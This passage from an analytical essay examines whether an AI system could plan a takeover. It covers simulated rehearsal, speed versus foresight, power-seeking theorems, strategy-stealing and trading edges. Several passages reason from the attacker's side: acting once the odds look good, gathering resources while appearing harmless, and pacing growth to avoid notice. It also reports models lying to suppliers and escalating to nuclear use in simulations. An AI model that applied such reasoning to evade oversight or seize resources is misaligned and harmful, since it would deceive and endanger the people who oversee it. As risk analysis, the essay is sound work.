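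Payne did not have people play the same game, and the game's design may have encouraged aggression. For example, some leaders were told that the opportunity might not come again, and a random mechanism sometimes made an action more violent than the model had intended. But the models' willingness to use nuclear weapons fits earlier research, cited by Rivera and colleagues, in which wargames that relied heavily on computers led to nuclear use more often than those that left decisions to people.

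### How a planner could be misled

A simulator that is fairly accurate for one move can be useless for a long plan. Suppose it overstates the coach company's growth by 3% every month. After two years, the company would expect about twice as many passengers as it gets (1.03²⁴ ≈ 2). If the monthly errors were random, they would mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 15%. Language models err in consistent directions, such as predicting too little compromise and overly large effects, so their errors are more likely to build up. The company can limit the damage by comparing the simulation with its real sales every month and restarting it from the actual figures.

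Long simulations have other problems. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) reports that the agents' memory deteriorated over long periods and that their behaviour could grow more alike. It also warns that agents may replay real events from their training data, which is a particular problem in a crisis without precedent. A simulator built in 2021 would probably have learned about the West's mild response to the annexation of Crimea, and it might have given Russian planners the same wrong forecast they reached on their own.

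Searching for the best plan makes the simulator's errors more harmful, because the search tends to select plans that the simulator overrates. Suppose a planner tries 1,000 plans whose real values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds a random error to each, also drawn from a bell curve. The plan with the best simulated result then turns out as follows.

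| Standard deviation of the simulator's error | Simulated value of the best-looking plan | Its real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

A worse simulator makes the chosen plan look better. Rehearsal still helps in this example, since even the worst simulator leads to a better-than-average plan. But a planner that trusted the simulated value would be far too confident. An AI that waited for good odds before attempting a takeover might therefore act too early and alert people, unless it discounted its own results.

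Real simulators can also have a few very large errors, and a thorough search will tend to find those first. In the Diplomacy experiments by Duffy and colleagues, a message disguised as an administrator's command worked on language models almost three times as often as ordinary lies. A planner practising on simulated ministers could discover the same trick and mistake it for an effective negotiating technique.

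Even an accurate simulator goes out of date when the planner acts on it, because real opponents notice and respond. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, because it usually held back and its opponents came to expect that. With a deadline, it won six of eight, though those games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. In one game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns making threats that went further than its actions. Gemini saw the pattern and forecast a conventional offensive on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign, which the game's random mechanism then raised to all-out war. Gemini had been right about its opponent for most of the game, but it was wrong on the turn that decided it.

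### Rehearsal by defenders

Governments can use the same tools. According to Rivera and colleagues, the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict by July 2023. Payne suggests having models play thousands of games to test deterrence or alliance commitments, if researchers first establish how the models differ from people.

Defenders have an advantage in doing this, because they can ask officials in the real ministry what they would do, hold an exercise and correct the simulated ministry to match. They can also have the AI system they are worried about play the attacker, instead of a simulation of it, though it may behave differently if it recognises the exercise. The same flaws could still mislead defenders. A simulated cabinet that never argues would make an emergency plan look faster than it is, and officials who relied on it might never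 practise settling a disagreement.

An attacker would find it harder to check its simulation without revealing its interest. But an AI system already in wide use would see how millions of people respond to ordinary requests, offers and refusals, which would probably make its simulated customers quite realistic. It would learn much less about how a cabinet behaves in an emergency, because emergencies are rare and cabinets mostly handle them in private.

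## Acting faster versus seeing further

An AI system that can't predict or simulate a cabinet's decision could still wait for the decision and respond within seconds. If quick reactions can replace foresight, the limits on forecasting matter much less, and the AI systems Karnofsky describes could make up for ordinary strategy by being fast.

### Boyd's loop

The best-known theory of winning through speed comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who turned to military history after he retired. He divided decision-making into four steps (observe, orient, decide and act), known as the OODA loop. Orienting means working out what the observations mean. After acting, the decision-maker observes the new situation and starts again.

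One of Boyd's examples was the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. According to *Non-Book Review*, an essay about one of his briefings, comparing the performance of two aircraft covers only the "act" step. The F-86's bubble-shaped canopy gave its pilot a better view, so he could notice a change sooner. Boyd generalised this in slides published after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). He thought that a side with a faster rhythm confuses its opponents, because they can't form an accurate picture of what is happening.

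Suppose the coach company can change its fares overnight, while its rival's board meets only on Mondays. On Tuesday the company halves the coastal fare. The board matches the cut the following Monday, but by then the company has put its fare back up and moved its coaches inland. The rival is now losing money by matching an offer that no longer exists. *Initial Thoughts On Boyd* (2019) describes how such errors could compound, and the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* states that the faster side's advantage grows with every cycle. *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles* quotes the manual in order to dispute it.

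But a slow opponent can sometimes choose a response that doesn't depend on up-to-date information. Random play in rock-paper-scissors works as well for a slow player as for a fast one. The rival could likewise set one sensible fare for the whole summer and ignore the company's manoeuvres.

### Objections from strategists

Some of Boyd's admirers think that reducing his OODA loop to speed misrepresents him. Frans Osinga, in a book excerpted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), calls the emphasis on speed the first misconception about the loop, although he accepts that Boyd often encouraged it. Boyd also wanted commanders to know when to slow down. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) adds that timing matters as much as speed, and attributes Napoleon's trouble at Borodino and Lee's at Gettysburg to poor timing.

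An actor can also make decisions faster than it gets the evidence it needs for them. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre JAPCC, warns that a side may rush through its loop so quickly that it loses touch with its opponent's. If the coach company changed its fares ten times a day, most passengers would not notice until the evening, so the company would learn from only one of its ten decisions.

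It is less clear that the loop describes strategy at all. From the Green Notebook's *The Weakness of OODA* (2021) objects that a rule for being faster than one opponent ignores the next opponent, and that Napoleon's victories provoked an alliance against France. Thomas Greenwood and Frank Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, argue in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that strategy is less about deciding fast than about understanding the right problem. They also point out that commanders, allies and specialists make strategy together, whereas Boyd's pilot was alone in a cockpit.

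*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports that military experts disagreed on whether the loop suits the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across all its services. One thought it useful only for tactics, while another would extend it to a whole theatre of war. A third said there is usually enough warning before the fighting starts that nobody has to hurry.

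Another criticism of the OODA loop, made in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021), is that it leaves out planning and delays in the system, and so makes speed seem too important. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer developed a version called the Dynamic OODA loop to fix this.

### What a delay costs

A small model shows how much those delays matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the coach company wants to know how many people will travel on a route each day. Demand drifts at random, so the company's typical error after t days without new information is

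10 × √t

passengers. The error grows with the square root because some of the daily changes cancel out. If the company acts on 9-day-old information, its error is 30. If it acts on 1-day-old information, its error is 10.

The company could instead keep the 9-day delay and forecast better. Suppose a skilled forecaster can recognise the causes of half the drift in advance. This lowers the variance (the square of the typical error) from 900 to 450, and the typical error from 30 to √450, or about 21. If there are no other delays, cutting the delay in half, to 4.5 days, gives exactly the same error, so the company can reduce the error equally well by acting faster or by forecasting better.

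There may also be an execution lag, the time between a decision and its effect. If the regulator requires 8 days' notice of any change to the timetable, each change has to suit the demand 8 days later, however quickly the company decides on it.

| Time to decide | Execution lag | Foresight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | none | none | 30 |
| 1 day | none | none | 10 |
| 9 days | none | removes half the variance | 21 |
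| 4.5 days | none | none | 21 |
| 1 day | 8 days | none | 30 |
| 1 hour | 8 days | none | 28 |
| 1 day | 8 days | removes half the variance | 21 |

Deciding 24 times as fast lowers the error only from 30 to about 28, while foresight still lowers it to 21. In general, if a decision takes d days and its execution lag is L days, even an instant decision removes only d/(d + L) of the variance. Here it removes one-ninth, or 11%, so a forecaster who could foresee an eighth of the drift would do better than a planner who decided instantly. If the decision took a day and the lag were an hour, deciding instantly would remove 96%.

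Slow information has the same effect as a slow regulator. A company that receives its passenger figures once a month can't make them arrive sooner by thinking faster.

The model also simplifies how situations change. A long delay would be much more harmful if errors doubled every few days, as in a weather forecast, and less harmful if demand always returned to a stable average, because the error would eventually stop growing. A forecaster who removes half the variance at nine days might remove almost none at five years, in which case neither speed nor foresight would help much.

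### Dogfights, laws and alliances

In close air combat, aircraft respond to their controls almost at once, so thinking time makes up a large part of the total delay. In August 2020, an AI system beat a human pilot in a simulated dogfight run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (Mind Matters, 2022). Breaking Defense reports that in a DARPA test in September 2023, an AI system flew a modified F-16 against an F-16 with a human pilot at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

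The published results give little evidence of whether speed decided the dogfights. Officials told Defense One (2024) that the AI agents "performed well", but did not say who won. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights and says the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. In 2023, DARPA reported some differences between live flights and simulations, as it had expected.

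Extra speed may not help even in a fast contest. AlphaStar, for example, played no better without its limit on actions. Still, a fast AI with ordinary foresight would have the best chance against a slower, more farsighted opponent in contests with very short lags, such as high-frequency trading and attacks on computer networks.

A company that wants a new law can draft it in minutes with AI, but then has to wait for ministers, committees and votes. Parliament's deliberation is part of its own decision cycle, but for the company it is execution lag. An AI system with its own aims would face the same delay with every institution whose consent it needed.

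Alliances can take even longer, because every member has to agree. After Finland and Sweden applied to NATO, Finland joined within a year, in April 2023, but Sweden had to wait until March 2024, mainly because Turkey and Hungary delayed their approval. Faster planning by Sweden could have done little to shorten that delay.

Building things takes time too. Boyd, who could win a mock dogfight in under 40 seconds, complained that the Pentagon took more than 20 years to acquire some weapons. Greenwood and Hoffman note that financial sanctions and the mobilisation of industry also take effect well after governments order them.

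These lags can shrink when people are alarmed. In March 2020 the British parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it. An AI that expected legislation to take years might see the law it most needed to avoid pass within a week.

A takeover would probably involve both kinds of contest. A fast AI might do a lot of damage on computer networks before ministers had met. But to keep control permanently, it would need electricity, new hardware and people or robots to maintain them, all of which depend on construction and cooperation. It could use its speed to think for longer between slow steps, but that helps only as far as more thinking improves the plan.

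### Prediction and judgement in war

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay expect AI to make wars slower, though many people expect it to make them faster. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and judgement about what is worth doing more valuable. Their commercial example, according to Georgia Tech, is the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks have good maps, predictable traffic and an obvious goal, conditions that are rare in war.

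*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier essay by the same two authors, matches these parts of a decision to Boyd's loop: data to observing, prediction to orienting and judgement to deciding. They expect machines to do well at logistics, where data are plentiful and goals clear, and people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are limited and goals unclear. An opponent also has a strong incentive to change the problem once a machine solves it well, for example by feeding it false data or adopting unexpected aims.

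Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more AI to bring more people into each decision, since someone has to check the data and decide what the predictions are for, and each added person can cause delay. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a shorter article in The National Interest, they observe that AI had so far helped Ukraine hold out longer rather than sped up the war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is more reassuring about wars between human armies than about an AI takeover. By judgement they mean deciding how much each outcome is worth, and a system with its own goals would not have to consult anyone about that. It would still lack good data on unprecedented events, and its opponents could still change the problem it faced. But most of the delays that Goldfarb and Lindsay describe would slow the human side. In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI* (2022), James Johnson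 expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur.

Better data and faster analysis may not protect the defenders from surprise either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts but not to prevent strategic surprises, partly because leaders can misread or politicise even good intelligence.

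### What defenders give up by automating

Defenders can use AI to speed up their own decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the Pentagon's Thunderforge project, which aims to build AI agents into military planning. Automation could remove much of an attacker's speed advantage where lags are short, and where they are long, defenders lose little by letting people decide.

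People who automate a decision give up some control, because they have to decide what the system should do before they know the circumstances. Suppose an automatic system checks a power company's network for attacks every hour and shuts the network down when it detects one. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, the system will shut the network down by mistake about nine times a year. A person who looked at each alarm first might prevent most of these shutdowns, but a real attack would have more time to spread.

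An attacker who learned what sets off the alarm could also cause shutdowns. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicts that finding such weaknesses in neural networks will become a permanent part of military strategy, and the attacks on KataGo suggest that even very strong systems have them. The same article notes that people tend to defer to authorities, including machines, so a human supervisor may approve whatever the system recommends.

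People also lose skills that they stop using. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites an Air France flight on which the autopilot disengaged and the crew made bad decisions because they had too little practice flying without it. A ministry that let AI handle every small emergency might have the same difficulty when a system failed or officials stopped trusting it. If Christiano is right that defensive systems might side with the attackers, officials would most need their own skills during an attack, after a long time relying on AI.

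One compromise is to automate only actions that people can easily undo. A bank's software can freeze a suspicious payment for a few hours while someone investigates, and a network can disconnect one computer without shutting down the rest. In the model, a temporary freeze slows the drift, so a day of human deliberation does less harm. An attacker could respond by provoking so many freezes that staff began to lift them without investigating.

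## Gathering resources and options instead of planning in detail

A coach company that can't foresee next year's demand or change its timetable quickly can still prepare by saving cash, staying on good terms with the city council and renting depots by the year instead of buying them. An AI system that prepared for a takeover in this way would need much less foresight or speed, because it could wait for a good opportunity and would already have the means to use it.

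Option value is the value of keeping choices open until more is known. Suppose either the coastal or the inland route will be profitable next year, with equal odds. A depot on the profitable route earns €10 million, and a depot on the other earns nothing. A company that buys a depot today earns €5 million on average, but a company that can wait until it knows which route is profitable earns €10 million, so waiting is worth €5 million. If the company's forecasts were right 80% of the time, it would earn €8 million on average by buying today, and waiting would be worth only €2 million. Flexibility is therefore worth most to poor forecasters. It is worth nothing if the company must commit before it learns which route is profitable, or if a rival has bought every depot by then.

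Gathering information also postpones the decision until the planner knows more. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) relates this to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an ideally rational planner worse off on average, because the planner can always ignore it. But in practice, getting information takes time or money, and asking for it may reveal what the planner intends.

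### Goals that serve other goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would still try to survive, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, and his list also includes better technology. According to the thesis, some means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. In his example, even a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of π would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats.

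Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are right, people could predict part of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goal, and the AI could make progress before it knew exactly how it would reach that goal.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and each state gives it a reward. A goal is a complete list of these rewards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For any state s, let V(s) be the largest total reward the agent can collect from there, with later rewards discounted, and let R(s) be the reward for being in s now. The power of the state is then

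Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over many goals.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward, however far ahead the agent looks.

Suppose an agent that cares only about where it ends up comes to a fork. The left path leads to one end state, which the agent can never leave. The right path leads to a junction where it can choose any of three such end states. The four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties don't matter. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so three-quarters of goals favour going right. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75, while a single one averages 0.5. By the formula, these averages are also the power of the junction and the left-hand end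 state, respectively.

With n end states on the right, both the share of goals that favour going right and the average best reward are n/(n + 1). The average best reward rises by 0.25 when n increases from 1 to 3, but by only 0.09 when n increases from 9 to 99. A few good alternatives therefore provide most of the benefit, at least if the alternatives are equally promising.

The result doesn't require independent draws. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, to the end states, and the largest is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this. Suppose the agent's options on one side include a copy of its options on the other, and it can reach the states on each side only by choosing that side. Then at least as many ways of reshuffling any goal's rewards among the states strictly favour the larger side as the smaller one.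 A copy here is a set of options that matches the other side's options once the states are relabelled.

Many models represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, most possible goals favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

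Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. The theorem concerns agents that always choose the best action in a finite world they can fully observe. Even superhuman programs rarely play perfectly, and most real tasks hide part of the situation. The theorem also gives equal weight to every reshuffling of a goal, whereas developers try to choose good goals. In some environments, most goals are better achieved without seeking power.

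The theorem also applies less to agents with poor foresight than it may seem to. Its agent knows what its actions will do, or at least the odds, and the uncertainty is an observer's, about the agent's goal. The same arithmetic works for an agent that doesn't yet know which end state will turn out best, but only if it finds out at the junction. If it has to choose among the three without learning anything, it gets 0.5 on average, no more than on the left. So an agent that collects options still has to understand events, but it can do so later, when they are easier to judge.

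### Finding power useful and pursuing it

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would probably help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. To predict what an AI will do, we need to know what it would find useful, how much time and effort getting it would take, the risks, and the AI's alternatives.

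Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and asks which choices they would favour. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires unchanged, and towards choices that offer more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

The least obvious bias is the one against leaving things to chance. An act with one certain result may bring exactly what the AI wants or what it doesn't want, while an act that could lead almost anywhere has a middle-range expected value for most desires. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. This bias can work against gathering resources. Self-improvement, for example, may leave more to chance because the AI can't know what its improved self will choose.

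Gallow's result depends on sampling an AI's desires separately for each complete way the world could turn out, so liking one outcome doesn't make the AI more likely to like a similar one. But someone who wants paperclips usually wants them however they came about, and money is useful because it can get you the same thing by many routes. His model leaves out much of that regularity. His result is a good argument against inferring a desire for resources from pure ignorance about an AI's goals, but a weaker one against expecting that desire in systems trained to achieve particular results.

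In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. An argument for takeover needs the third claim, and evidence for the first two doesn't establish it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

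Thorstad also raises a problem for the theorem. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an AI can do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there and never leaving, so developers would have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If one replies that a clever AI would see that these states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the AI will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

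Thorstad argues that the values a model learns in training are not random. A person who helps an old lady across the street isn't just lucky not to want to rob her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. That answer is weak evidence of how the model would act, because the language models that ran simulated vending machines could presumably have explained why lying is wrong, and several of them still lied to suppliers.

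### When one option is better than another

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one choice leaves open every possibility another does and adds more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If it extends the possibilities in every direction, as more money might, almost any agent will prefer it and accept at least a small risk to get it. In the fork example, an agent that will learn the rewards at the junction does better on average by going right if the risk of ending up with nothing is below one-third, since 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5.

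Most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them without information about the agent's goals. For example, if there are four possible outcomes, one choice might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely, while another might let it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent for which three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 does better with the first choice, but an agent for which only one outcome is worth 1 does better with the second.

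| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| One good outcome, three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The coach company faces the same choice when it decides whether to spend its savings on insurance or expansion, and the goal of gathering power doesn't settle which is better. An AI deciding whether to spend its money on allies, computers or secrecy would likewise need some idea of what threats it would face.

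The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which is at least as good as any other position for every agent in Tarsney's framework. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about AI systems that have a good chance of such power than about systems in a world of many competing powers. This fits Carlsmith's point that motives matter less when a takeover would be easy. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI close to victory and much weaker for one that is still far from it.

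### Could people copy the strategy?

Resource gathering is easy to understand, so rivals can do it too. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, supposes that AI systems with goals people don't share control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He assumes that for any strategy the AI systems use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. If people formed 99 such groups, each would do as well as the AI systems, and together they would keep 99% of the influence. Christiano took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor.

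The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If an AI makes money by a certain method, an AI that serves people can use the same method and pay the money into their account. People don't need to know yet how they will use it, because the aim is flexible influence for later. Alliances are harder to copy. An agent that works only with those who share its values has an advantage if its values are common, so a majority can copy a minority's strategy, but a minority can't copy a majority's.

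An AI also has to grow its resources as fast as people do to keep its share. If it started with 1% and both its resources and people's doubled every year, it would stay at 1%. If its resources doubled every six months instead, it would catch up in about 6.6 years, because people would start with 99 times as much and that ratio would halve each year.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build very capable AI systems but not ones that share their goals. Building a smarter AI would then help the AI's side rather than people. So someone who accepts Christiano's other worry, that defensive systems might side with the attackers, should not expect copying to provide much protection.

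People also have weaknesses that an AI may not share. They need a habitable environment, which an AI could threaten. An AI that does whatever its owner wants can go wrong if somebody manipulates the owner. Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than complicated human values. People want to spend some of their resources on enjoying their lives. If they hold 99% of resources and invest only a tenth of that in long-run influence, while the AI invests all of its 1%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment (1/(1 + 9.9)). In a later talk, Carlsmith worried that good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that aim only at growth, even if people had solved alignment.

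A minority can also gain by doing what the majority won't, such as threatening to destroy everything unless it gets half, or taking risks with everyone's survival. AI systems whose goals are easy to state precisely may find it easier than people do to merge their efforts. Christiano's remaining exceptions are changes in values from one generation to the next, institutions that pursue their own agendas, and the possibility that much of a civilisation's influence runs through simulations of it. He doesn't think the assumption is really true, but considers it a good enough approximation to reason with.

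In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a complex or subtle strategy they don't understand. Christiano imagined people telling a trustworthy AI to acquire influence for them and keep them in control of it, so they wouldn't need to follow every step. The objection is much stronger against deep plans than against saving money or buying computers. So an AI that simply accumulates resources because it can't make deep plans is using the kind of strategy people can copy most easily.

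Another commenter wondered how people could have solved alignment and still face hostile AI systems with 1% of the world's resources. In Karnofsky's scenario, by contrast, AI systems already do much of the world's work for every company and government, so the 99% of resources that people hold would depend on systems that might change sides.

### Opposition to a growing power

Christiano ends by noting that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. In international relations, balance-of-power theory holds that states tend to join forces against a state that threatens to dominate them. Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources and faces three rivals that compete with each other and have 20 units each. By the contest formula with equal skill and m = 1, the AI would beat a single rival a third of the time. If it doubled its resources, its chance would rise to half. But if its growth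 drove the three rivals together, it would face 60 units and win only a quarter of the time, which is worse than its odds against a single rival before it grew.

Germany made a mistake of this kind before the First World War. From 1898 it built a large battle fleet, partly because Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz expected that Britain would then avoid conflict and make concessions. He also assumed Britain was unlikely to settle its quarrels with France and Russia. But Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and built more battleships. Whether the fleet helped Germany depended on a prediction about three other governments, and that prediction was wrong.

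Growing powers don't always provoke alliances against them. After the Cold War, the United States was far stronger than any other state, yet most large economies remained its allies. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states unite against threats more than against power as such, and that they judge threats by intentions and distance as well as strength. An AI could exploit this by appearing harmless and useful. People might welcome its growth while it was making them richer, but it would still need to know what would change their minds.

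Many resources also depend on other people's consent. A bank can freeze an account, a cloud company can switch off rented computers, and allies can leave. The foreign reserves that Russia lost access to in 2022 were a sensible preparation for many kinds of trouble, but Russia failed to predict that other countries would freeze them. Resources that an AI controlled directly, such as its own power plants, would be safer from this, but they take years to build and are hard to hide.

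Predicting opposition is easier than predicting the whole course of events. An AI can gather resources in small steps, watch how officials react, and stop if they become suspicious. But it would need to interpret their reactions correctly, and some reactions come too late to serve as warnings. Officials might also stay quiet while they prepare to act.

The AI would also have to choose how fast to grow. In the example where it catches up with humanity in 6.6 years, its resources grow almost 10,000-fold, which would be very hard to hide. Slower growth would attract less attention but give people more time to copy the strategy or take its resources away.

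## What trading algorithms show about strategy against adapting rivals

An AI that wanted to outgrow everyone else would need a way of making money that its rivals could not quickly copy or block. Financial markets have a long record of how well such methods last. Anyone with money can start trading, the other traders are trying to take that money, and profits and losses are clear. A trading firm can try thousands of ideas a year against opponents who change their methods in response, while the coach company may wait three years to learn whether its strategy worked.

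### How an edge decays

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, associated with the economist Eugene Fama, prices already reflect the available information. If traders knew that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today and push the price up. If that were true, nobody could beat the market for long except by luck or by taking more risk.

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz replied that prices can't reflect all information when information costs money. If they did, nobody would pay for research, and then nothing would put the information into prices. Suppose mispriced shares offer €10 million a year to the firms that study them, the firms split it equally, and research costs each firm €1 million. Firms will enter until there are ten, and each will only cover its costs. If AI cut the cost to €100,000 for everybody, a hundred firms would enter and again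 only cover their costs. But if only one firm had the cheaper method, it would make a profit of €900,000 a year until the others caught up.

In 2004, Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis, which treats traders somewhat like competing species that learn by trial and error and sometimes die out. Under this hypothesis, a strategy can work for years, stop working once too many rivals use it, and work again after they leave.

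McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how the returns from trading strategies changed after the strategies were published. For each of 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to later share returns, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares the study favoured and bet against the opposite fifth. In the studies' own data, these portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop is partly due to flukes that the original researchers found by searching through many patterns. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the other 32 percentage points of the post-publication drop to investors who learned from the studies.

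After publication, returns fell the most for the most profitable strategies, while strategies that required risky or thinly traded shares kept more of their returns. The average portfolio still earned about a quarter of a per cent a month over about 13 years after publication. So Christiano's assumption that rivals can copy a strategy holds only roughly, even when the strategy is published in a journal.

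### Medallion

Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, does not publish its methods. Its Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman.

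At that rate, $1 million would have become about $6.7 trillion in 31 years (1.66³¹ ≈ 6.7 million), several times the value of any company in 2018. Medallion couldn't grow like that. The newsletter Quant Enthusiasts (2026) reports that Renaissance caps the fund at roughly $10 billion and pays the profits out to insiders every year, because its trading edge shrinks as the fund grows.

The reason is that buying a share raises its price. Suppose a trader correctly expects a share to rise by 0.5%, and every €1 million the trader spends raises the average price paid by 0.01%. Spending €x million then earns

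x × (0.5% − 0.01% × x).

The best amount is €25 million, which earns €62,500. Spending €50 million earns nothing, and spending more loses money. If the trader foresaw a rise of 1% instead, the best amount would be €50 million and the profit €250,000, so doubling the foreseen rise quadruples the maximum profit. In the contest formula, more resources could always make up for less skill, but in this model they can't.

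Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, which have done much worse than Medallion. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* quotes the finance professor Bradford Cornell, who found their returns "relatively mundane". Being part of the same firm evidently wasn't enough to reproduce Medallion's record.

### Races measured in millionths of a second

Some trading depends almost entirely on speed. Suppose a share trades at €10 on two exchanges, and its price on one jumps to €10.05. For a moment, somebody's offer to sell at €10 still stands on the other. Fast traders race to accept that offer while the seller races to cancel it.

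Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. These included failed attempts to trade, which showed who lost each race. A typical large company's shares had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. The races made up about 22% of trading in those shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

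An average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all such races in the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. A $10 billion fund earning Medallion's average return would make $6.6 billion a year. So one fund with better predictions could earn about as much as the winners of all those races combined, even though, under the delay model, speed should matter most where orders take effect almost at once.

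Trading firms can profit from a small edge because they can use it many times. Robert Mercer, a former head of Renaissance, described quantitative investing as being right 50.75% of the time. If wins and losses are the same size and independent, a trader with that record is only slightly more likely to win than lose on one trade, but has about a 93% chance of being ahead after 10,000. An AI attempting a takeover would get far fewer than 10,000 independent tries, so an edge that makes a trader rich might be of almost no use to it.

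The races also depend on the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time, so somebody always comes first even when everyone learns the news together. An exchange could collect orders and match them in frequent batches, which would remove the reward for being a few millionths of a second faster. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this would lower a main cost of trading for investors by 17%. People who control the rules can therefore cancel a speed advantage without being fast themselves, although the firms that profit from the races have a reason to oppose the change.

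### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Rival algorithms do not always compete away each other's profits. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, by punishing any program that departed from those prices. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading programs in a simulated stock market earned extra profit.

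In the main experiments, two programs know an asset's true value and trade on the difference between that value and the price. Heavy trading moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for both. Their combined profit would be highest if both held back, but each can earn more by trading heavily while the other holds back.

The programs use Q-learning, in which each keeps a table of estimates, called Q, of how much every order size will earn in every situation. After a trade, it changes one entry:

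new Q = 0.99 × old Q + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best Q in the next situation).

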